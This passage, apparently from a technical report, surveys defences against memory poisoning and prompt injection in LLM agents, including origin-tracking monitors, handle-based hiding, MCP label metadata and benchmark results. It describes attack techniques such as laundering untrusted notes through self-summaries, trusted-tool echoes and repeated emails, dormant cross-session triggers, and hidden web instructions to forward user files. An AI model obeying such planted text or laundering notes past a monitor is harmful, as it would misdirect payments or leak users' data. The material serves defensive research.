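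Cleaning the finished summary left a gap of 0.086. Deleting toxic messages before the summariser read them reduced the gap to 0.0004, but also hid those messages from the replying agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should clean text before summarising it.

This effect has been called "memory laundering", though this report uses "laundering" slightly differently. A summary that says a discussion has become heated may be accurate. It becomes laundered when the system treats the fact that it passed the toxicity filter as a reason to trust it.

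### Fixing the origin when the agent writes

Yedidel Louck of Ariel University proposes in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026) that a note's wording should play no part in deciding what it may do. The paper describes three channels through which an attacker can launder a note:

| Channel | How it works | In the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent rewrites outside text as its own note | The summariser condenses the supplier's email |
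| Echo by a trusted tool | A trusted tool returns text that an outsider supplied | The company's database returns a comment that someone pasted from the email |
| Manufactured agreement | Several untrusted items repeat the same claim | The attacker sends the new account number in three emails |

In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a program called the monitor records each note's origin when it is written. Notes from the user or a trusted tool may justify actions, the agent's own notes may only inform answers, and notes from outside may do nothing by themselves. The system closes the first two channels by giving the status of outside text to anything the agent derives from it and to the output of any tool that received it as input.

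Before a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It takes the detail that matters most, such as the account that will receive the money.
2. It looks for untrusted notes that led the agent to this detail. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the detail. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
4. It looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, it uses it up and allows the action.
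5. Otherwise it refuses.

Step 3 doesn't count repeated emails, which closes the third channel. Two trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no common supplier of data. The user's authorisation specifies the tool, the detail and the amount, and can be used only once, unlike PerMIT's reusable confirmations.

For invoice 2081, no trusted source confirms the account ending in 7702, so the monitor would refuse the transfer unless the clerk authorised it.

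### Three theorems

Louck adapts the idea of non-malleable information flow to memory. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to a note x, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted, and let τ be any sequence of the three laundering tricks. A defence is malleable if, for some note and some sequence,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

The three theorems concern a small agent model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. A program checked every state this model can reach.

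1. **Judging by content fails.** If the decision to act depends on a note's content, or on a record of its ancestry that can be worked out from the content, an attacker can break it. The program found a three-step attack: store an untrusted note, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. **Recording the origin at the time of writing is necessary.** Without it, the model reaches an unsafe state.
3. **Origin plus controlled promotion is sufficient.** With the full rules, all 3,270 reachable states are safe.

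A further computer check shows that no single step from a state that meets the rules can break them. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions, but leaves a complete computer proof to later work.

The theorems prove less than their wording suggests. Taken literally, the first covers even a defence that refuses everything, but no attacker can launder a note past that. It needs the added assumption that the defence approves some notes and that an attacker can imitate them, which is realistic for notes in ordinary language. The second shows that this particular design fails without one of its parts, but doesn't rule out another design that works without that part. In the third, the rule that permits an action in the model is the same as the definition of a safe action, as Louck points out in the proof. The check confirms that nothing else in the model gets around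 the rule, but it can't show that a real monitor would record the right origins.

### The benchmark

Louck compared five rules on eight models, with tasks from twelve fields such as finance, travel and healthcare:

| Rule | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
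| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust notes that look harmless | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace each note's ancestry | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column covers legitimate requests that rely on outside information from a single source. TMA-NM interrupts the user for each of them, which is partly a drawback. Louck has no data on how often two independent sources exist in practice. The interruptions could be frequent for a company whose suppliers mostly send their details by email.

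The row for information-flow control is the most questionable one. It is identical to the row for no defence because, according to the appendix, the rule treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, on the assumption that nobody has tampered with it. *PerMIT*, published in October 2026, argues that the result doesn't show that CaMeL or FIDES would fail. *PerMIT* presents a competing design, but its objection can be checked against Louck's own description of the rule. If the memory tool stores labels, as Costa and colleagues assume in their loop, the bank tool still blocks payment of invoice 2081. The row is a fair warning to developers, though, because connecting FIDES to a memory without labels would create the weakness shown in the table.

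The comparison with content checks has better support. Louck also had a model score each note for malice and varied the blocking threshold. To stop every laundered attack, the system had to block every legitimate action. When it allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. In a test with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them, 50% of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none of 96 succeeded against the protected one. Both agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate tasks. The monitor keeps its own record of the notes' origins, so Mem0's rewriting could not erase them.

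### Finding the sources of a note and the notes behind an action

All of Louck's guarantees depend on the monitor labeling each origin correctly. This is easy for a single email, which arrives through a known channel. But a memory writer reads a whole session at once, and under TMA-NM a derived note is only as trusted as its least trusted source. If every message in the session counts as a source, this becomes the same rule that blocked all the required actions in AuthMem-Bench. If a model picks the sources instead, the guarantee depends on the model picking them correctly. The main benchmark doesn't test this because each note in it already has an origin.

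Step 2 of the monitor's check has a similar difficulty. The monitor has to identify which notes led the agent to choose an account, and there may be ten in the prompt. Methods for measuring influence inside a model aren't reliable enough for this when an attacker is trying to manipulate the results. Louck looked for matching text in one of the supporting studies, which had no successful attacks in 4,032 runs, but acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. An agent could also piece together an account number from several notes, none of which contains all of it.

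As a remedy, the paper suggests attaching a token to each value and carrying that token wherever the value goes, "as in CaMeL/Fides". TMA-NM therefore needs the kind of tracking that information-flow control provides, although a stand-in for it did badly in the benchmark. The two approaches seem to me to fit together better than the table implies, because information-flow control tracks values within a session and TMA-NM adds rules for storing them and for raising their status later.

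Trusted sources can fail too. Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker take over some of the sources that confirm a detail:

| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two with a common supplier, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two with a common supplier, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
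| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the monitor knows about the common supplier. A company would have to find such links itself, for example by learning that its supplier registry and its accounting software take bank details from the same data provider. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments, and the user's own authorisation for the most dangerous ones.

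### Hiding stored text from the planner

TMA-NM lets the planner read untrusted notes and restricts only what it does afterwards, so a planted note can still slant the agent's answers. To prevent this, *PerMIT* extends the dual-model pattern to memory. The planner can read only what the user typed or confirmed and what the planner itself wrote. For everything else, it receives a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the content. A quarantined model searches the untrusted notes.

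In one example, an agent looks up a dentist on the web, and one of the pages contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent saves notes from the search. In a later session, the user asks it to email the dentist's number to a relative:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the number and receives a handle.
2. It calls the email tool with the relative's address, which the user has typed, and the handle as the message.
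3. The program finds the text behind the handle and displays it in full, together with its source and the user's request.
4. If the text is the phone number, the user accepts it and the program sends the email. If it is the hidden instruction, the user rejects it and nothing goes out.

A proof about the planner's behaviour accompanies the one about its actions. Take two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, but with different untrusted notes in memory. Then

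if displays(run 1) = displays(run 2), then behaviour(run 1) = behaviour(run 2)

Here "displays" covers everything the program showed for review and every decision that followed. Untrusted notes can therefore influence the planner only through something the person had a chance to see. A computer has checked the proof for a single user and any number of steps.

An attacker can still choose what appears on the screen, so if the clerk accepted the account number, the money for invoice 2081 would be lost. The proof about actions likewise assumes that whoever accepts a value intends to use it with that tool.

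In the tests, models made these decisions. *PerMIT* used Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant a dormant instruction in one session and trigger it in another. No attack succeeded when a model reviewed the displayed text. This is weak evidence for the defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the attacks also failed against that model without any defence. Kimi K2.5 is a better test, because 80% of the attacks succeeded when it used an ordinary searchable memory and none did with PerMIT. Even when the reviewer accepted everything, at most 10% succeeded on any of the four models, so much of the protection came from hiding the text. When the models reviewed their own requests, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless ones, and two small reviewing models rejected 8% to 32%.

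PerMIT also lets users share notes. Once enough different users have confirmed a note for a tool, others can use it without confirming it again. If someone objects, up to 31 later users vote, and 20 votes in favour restore the note. With assumed error rates for the reviewers, the chance that a harmful note gains shared status is at most 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more confirmations lowers this risk only up to a point, because voters remain just as likely to restore a harmful note. In simulations, the risk also rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

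In a trial with up to 90 agents solving telecom problems, none of the 12 planted notes gained shared status. But all the agents in a run used models from one family, which makes shared mistakes more likely, and the notes came from the researchers' own collection, so the trial didn't test an attacker who could keep revising them. With 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored lower on new tasks when given only the screened notes (0.80) than when given all of them (0.88), though the two sets differed in size as well.

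Shared confirmation works much better for advice on fixing a phone connection, which each user can try out, than for bank details, since ten clerks could all confirm the account ending in 7702 from the same email.

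## Passing labels between agents, tools and organisations

A label is easy to keep while one program runs the whole pipeline. But the company might buy its memory system and summariser from different suppliers, and the bank might run the transfer tool. The label then has to pass between organisations' software, and each receiving program has to interpret it correctly.

### Why a written warning gets lost

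The summariser could write the label into the line itself, as in "account ending 7702 (from an unverified email)". But the next model that shortens the line may cut the label, and an attacker can put a false one, such as "(verified by finance)", in the same place. Even an intact label works only if the model reading it takes it into account, and Hu and *When Memory Becomes Authority* both found models that often didn't.

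*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in protecting secrets. The researchers attacked assistants instructed to get consent before sharing someone's private data. The consent procedure started "when a request for information is received". In one attack, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork, so it never started the procedure. Three attacks of this kind leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, while older attacks leaked at most 3.0%.

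The paper's own system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share outside the agent's conversation. In the shared-document attack, it cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. A model still judges whether a text reveals a protected record, but that model doesn't read the conversation, and the agent can't skip the check.

Files lose their labels in much the same way. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that an agent can become a "label-stripping mechanism" when it processes a protected file without applying the file's label to its answer.

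A label should therefore travel as structured data, in a separate field that ordinary software writes and reads. The agent must not be able to edit that field. If the labels were in a file that the agent could edit, an injected command could change U to T. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an agent that can run commands may read configuration files and logs on its machine after a prompt injection. GitHub runs the agent and the gateway that handles its tool calls in separate containers, which are isolated environments for software.

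### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, such as one that reads a mailbox, and a client inside the agent program calls them. The protocol carries the calls, but Microsoft points out that it has no mechanism for deciding whether to allow them.

MCP messages can include a field called `_meta` for additional information. Microsoft's 2026 prototypes use it for labels and policies, as Microsoft's article describes:

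1. The client asks a server for a list of its tools. The server can include a policy in each tool's `_meta` field.
2. When a tool returns a result, the server puts the result's label in `_meta`. The client joins it to the context label.
3. The model requests another call, and the client attaches the labels.
4. A policy engine reads the call and its labels and decides to allow it, deny it or ask a person.
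5. If the call goes ahead, the server labels the new result according to the arguments and any other sources the tool consulted.

A label can apply to the whole call or to one argument. Suppose the company hides emails from the payment agent's planner. The planner takes the amount from a purchase order and passes on the account number without reading it. The client would send something like this, with the secrecy labels left out:

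```
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Brandt Paper",
    "amount": 8400,
    "account": "ending 7702"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "trusted" },
      "$.arguments.account": { "integrity": "untrusted" }
    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign stands for the whole call, and any argument without its own label inherits the call's label. The amount therefore inherits the trusted label, but the account has its own untrusted label, so the bank tool's policy has to check that label.

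A policy can also look up facts. Microsoft's sample policy for a messaging tool calls a separate read-only tool to list a channel's members, then compares them with the people allowed to read the message. A bank policy could check an account against the supplier registry in the same way.

Clients that don't recognise the labels ignore them and keep working. This makes the system easy to introduce, but the protection disappears without any error message. The project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that metadata of this kind can't change what off-the-shelf clients do without a shared standard. In March 2026, five proposals for new tool descriptions were open. One, by GitHub and OpenAI, covered trust and sensitivity and was still a draft. Microsoft also plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies.

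### What GitHub and Microsoft have released

| Software | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Adds a label to the results of some tools | Off unless the user requests it; other software must enforce the labels |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Keeps a context label, attaches it to calls and checks policies | Experimental; covers selected GitHub tools and no other servers |
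| Microsoft Agent Framework, for building agents | Tracks labels, checks policies and can hide untrusted text | Experimental; Python only |
| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Adds labels and policies to servers that lack them | Open-source prototype; covers selected tools |

GitHub labels data as trusted or untrusted depending on who can write it. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for GitHub's label code, explains that files in a public repository are untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them. Files in a private repository are trusted because only collaborators can change them. The May 2026 version treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories, but Microsoft's article describes private issues as trusted, so a company should check which rule its version follows.

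A test release of Copilot CLI has since added a way for extensions to control the metadata on outgoing MCP calls, according to GitHub's release notes. A company could use such an extension to attach its own labels. But the extension could also write false labels, so the company has to trust it as much as it trusts the policy engine.

### Tools that return no labels

Most existing tools return no labels, so the program needs a default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the Agent Framework feature in May, said that if a developer forgot to label a tool, the program would treat its output as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation says the default is untrusted and public.

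The new default is safer for payments, but it doesn't protect secrets. If the forgotten tool reads salary records, the program will treat them as public and may let the agent post them. Developers can set a stricter default.

The documentation also describes a different rule, in which a tool that declares no label passes on the combined label of its inputs. This works for a summariser, but a memory lookup for "invoices due Friday" has a trusted input, so it could return the attacker's account number labelled as trusted. To avoid this, developers should declare a label for every tool that brings in data.

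Another option is to use the hints that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers provide about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Microsoft suggests always allowing tools that only read from a closed system, and always asking a person before a destructive action. Results from tools that reach the outside world would be treated as untrusted. However, the MCP blog warns that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Many servers also provide no hints.

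*APPA*, published in July 2026, uses partial labels to delay the decision. If the payment agent reads a courier's page through an unlabelled tool, its context becomes (T, {courier tool}), meaning the courier tool has no label yet and everything else so far is trusted. The agent can still write a summary for the clerk. When it requests a transfer, the program must determine whether the courier tool is trusted. It does this with a "cast", an approved procedure that assigns the missing label. Each cast can grant only a limited amount of trust. If no suitable cast exists, the program refuses the transfer.

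A cast whose limit allows it to assign T can still do so wrongly, and the transfer then passes. *APPA*'s proof that partial labels are as safe as complete ones therefore assumes that casts never assign too much trust.

### Results that mix sources

A search can return text from many sources. The safe label for the result is the join of all their labels, but this rule is easy to get wrong. In *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026) first labelled a search result as public if any matching repository was public. That would have marked a private issue as safe to publish whenever the same search also returned a public one.

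The automated tests passed because they expected the same wrong answer. GitHub's AI reviewer found three other problems but missed this one, which a human colleague caught. In the corrected version, a person may read the combined result only if they have access to every private repository in it.

Computing these labels also took time. A search with results from 30 private repositories needed up to 60 extra requests, one for each repository's visibility and one for its list of collaborators. A few days later, GitHub replaced the lists with a single "private" marker. The client now looks up the actual readers only when data is about to leave.

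Using one label for a whole result also lets one untrusted item taint the rest, so a single emailed invoice can block all of Friday's payments. The Agent Framework lets a tool label each item separately, so the program can hide the emailed invoice and show the planner the ones that staff entered. The GitHub and OpenAI proposal for MCP also includes labels for individual items, according to a summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*.

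GitHub's automated workflows can remove low-trust items before the agent reads them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a GitHub-specific "guard" that labels each item. For example, it labels a review comment from a collaborator "approved" and a change already in the main version of the code "merged". A general-purpose monitor then compares the labels with what the workflow requires. By default, GitHub requires "approved" for public repositories and sets no minimum for private ones.

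A similar filter would let the company pay Friday's other bills on time, but it would remove Brandt Paper's invoice from the list. Someone would still have to review the removed items, or the company would miss genuine bills.

### Labels from another organisation

Suppose an outside firm runs the summariser and labels its output "trusted". The firm may be lying, or it may only mean that its own software produced the text. The company can't tell from the label, so it should combine the label with one it assigns to the channel:

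accepted label = label the sender claims ⊔ label the company gives the channel

An outside firm's label can add restrictions but never remove them. If the company gives the firm's channel the label U, data the firm labels T still ends up as U, because T ⊔ U = U. The same rule applies to secrecy, so if the firm marks a document as confidential, the company keeps that restriction even if it normally treats the channel as public.

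Policies from outside need the same caution, because a dishonest server could advertise a policy that allows every call to its own tools. The client should also apply its own policy and allow a call only if both policies permit it.

Organisations also use the same label to mean different things. "Approved" in GitHub's system refers to trust within a particular repository, and it doesn't show that anyone at another company has approved a payment. The receiving company has to decide what each outside label means for its own actions.

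Authentication can make the origin of a message more certain. A sender uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from a message, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact message. An authenticated connection shows which system is at the other end.

The signature should cover the label as well as the text. Otherwise, someone who intercepts the message could replace its label. The signature should also cover a timestamp and a number that the sender uses only once, so that nobody can reuse an old message, such as last month's genuine payment request.

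None of this would have stopped invoice 2081, which the attacker sent from Brandt Paper's own mailbox. Even a genuine message from the supplier could contain a mistyped account number.

A signature also doesn't show what the sender is allowed to decide. The company has to set that rule itself. Authentication makes the rule more useful because it limits who could have written the message to people with access to the supplier's key, instead of anyone on the internet.

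Outside servers can also attack through the descriptions of their tools, which the planner reads before it calls anything. A signature would show who wrote a description, but the text could still contain malicious instructions. *PrISM* (Anderson, 2026) presents a proxy for MCP that tracks untrusted data and uses a model to screen tool descriptions. On an existing set of injection attacks, the proxy reduced the worst-case success rate from 67.75% to 0.13%, but agents could do less on their own.

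### Recovering from a refusal

When the program refuses a call, an ordinary agent may keep trying or abandon the task. *APPA* tells the agent which permitted ways forward exist. It also checks a call against the label that the call itself would produce:

label to check = current label ⊔ label of the data the tool will read

This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. One tool in *APPA*'s tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check of its current label would allow the email. Adding the ledger's label before the check blocks it. The program also checks the result when it arrives, in case it doesn't match the tool's description.

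*APPA* proves that reading more data can never fix a refusal caused by low trust, because a join can't raise trust. A payment agent that responds to a refusal by looking for more emails will therefore never get the transfer through. Other routes can work:

| Why the program stopped | What could resolve it | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| A required step is missing | Complete the step, or get a waiver | Record the purchase order before paying |
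| The data is not trusted enough | Get approval for this exact call, or use approved software to replace or relabel the data | The clerk approves the transfer, or software takes the account from the registry |
| Reading something would lower the context label | Accept the lower label, or read it in an isolated branch | A branch reads the email and returns only the invoice number |

An approval covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the next transfer needs a new one.

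A branch inherits the main agent's current label, so it has to start before the main agent reads the email. If the branch returns a typed answer, the program checks the answer's format but not whether it is true, as with FIDES's typed outputs. The company must decide separately whether to trust the answer. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions. Any email it sent stays sent, and the shared log still records it.

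The researchers tested *APPA* with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. It completed 87% to 91% of the runs, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. A matching version with an open policy completed 88% to 93%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of runs.

The recovery routes accounted for most of the difference in task completion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without isolated branches and 35.0% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

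The researchers designed Bench-Corp to exercise *APPA*'s features, and the 600 runs repeat the same 20 tasks. AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, is a more independent test:

| AgentThreatBench, range across models and prompts | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a defence | 83.3–97.5% | 11.7–66.7% |
| *APPA* | 64.2–76.7% | 0% |

Security therefore reduced task success more here, although part of the drop came from scoring. Three memory tasks usually failed because the scorer required an exact phrase that the system's correct, typed answers didn't contain.

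Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. But *APPA* supplied the policies for those configurations, and the policies didn't specify exact recipients or the required order of steps. The results show how much depends on the policy, so they don't establish that FIDES is a worse system.

### Who writes the labels and policies

The developer of a tool usually knows best where its data comes from, while the company that runs the agent knows which actions are serious and who may decide on them. For example, the developer of a memory tool can make sure that each line keeps its label, but only the company can decide that a supplier's email may not determine which bank account to use.

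To add a server to Microsoft's gateway, someone has to do three jobs for each tool:

- describe the structure of its results
- write a Python function that works out the labels of those results
- write a policy or choose a built-in one

If the invoice pipeline used four tools (for the mailbox, memory, supplier registry and bank), that would take twelve pieces of work, and someone would have to review them whenever a tool changed. Microsoft's article doesn't estimate how long this takes.

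The Agent Framework offers an option that takes less work. A developer can add a short setting that blocks a tool from running in an untrusted context, or one that limits how confidential the context may be. But a single setting can't require a trusted account number while accepting an untrusted payment reference. A detailed policy is probably worth writing for a bank transfer tool but may not be for a calendar tool.

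Partial labels let a company spread out the work by starting with its most sensitive tools. The Agent Framework also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft recommends checking the log for what the policies would have blocked, and turning on enforcement once the number of false alarms is acceptable.

The log won't show when a developer has wrongly labelled data as trusted, though. To find such errors, the company has to send test invoices with false account numbers through the pipeline and check that none are paid.
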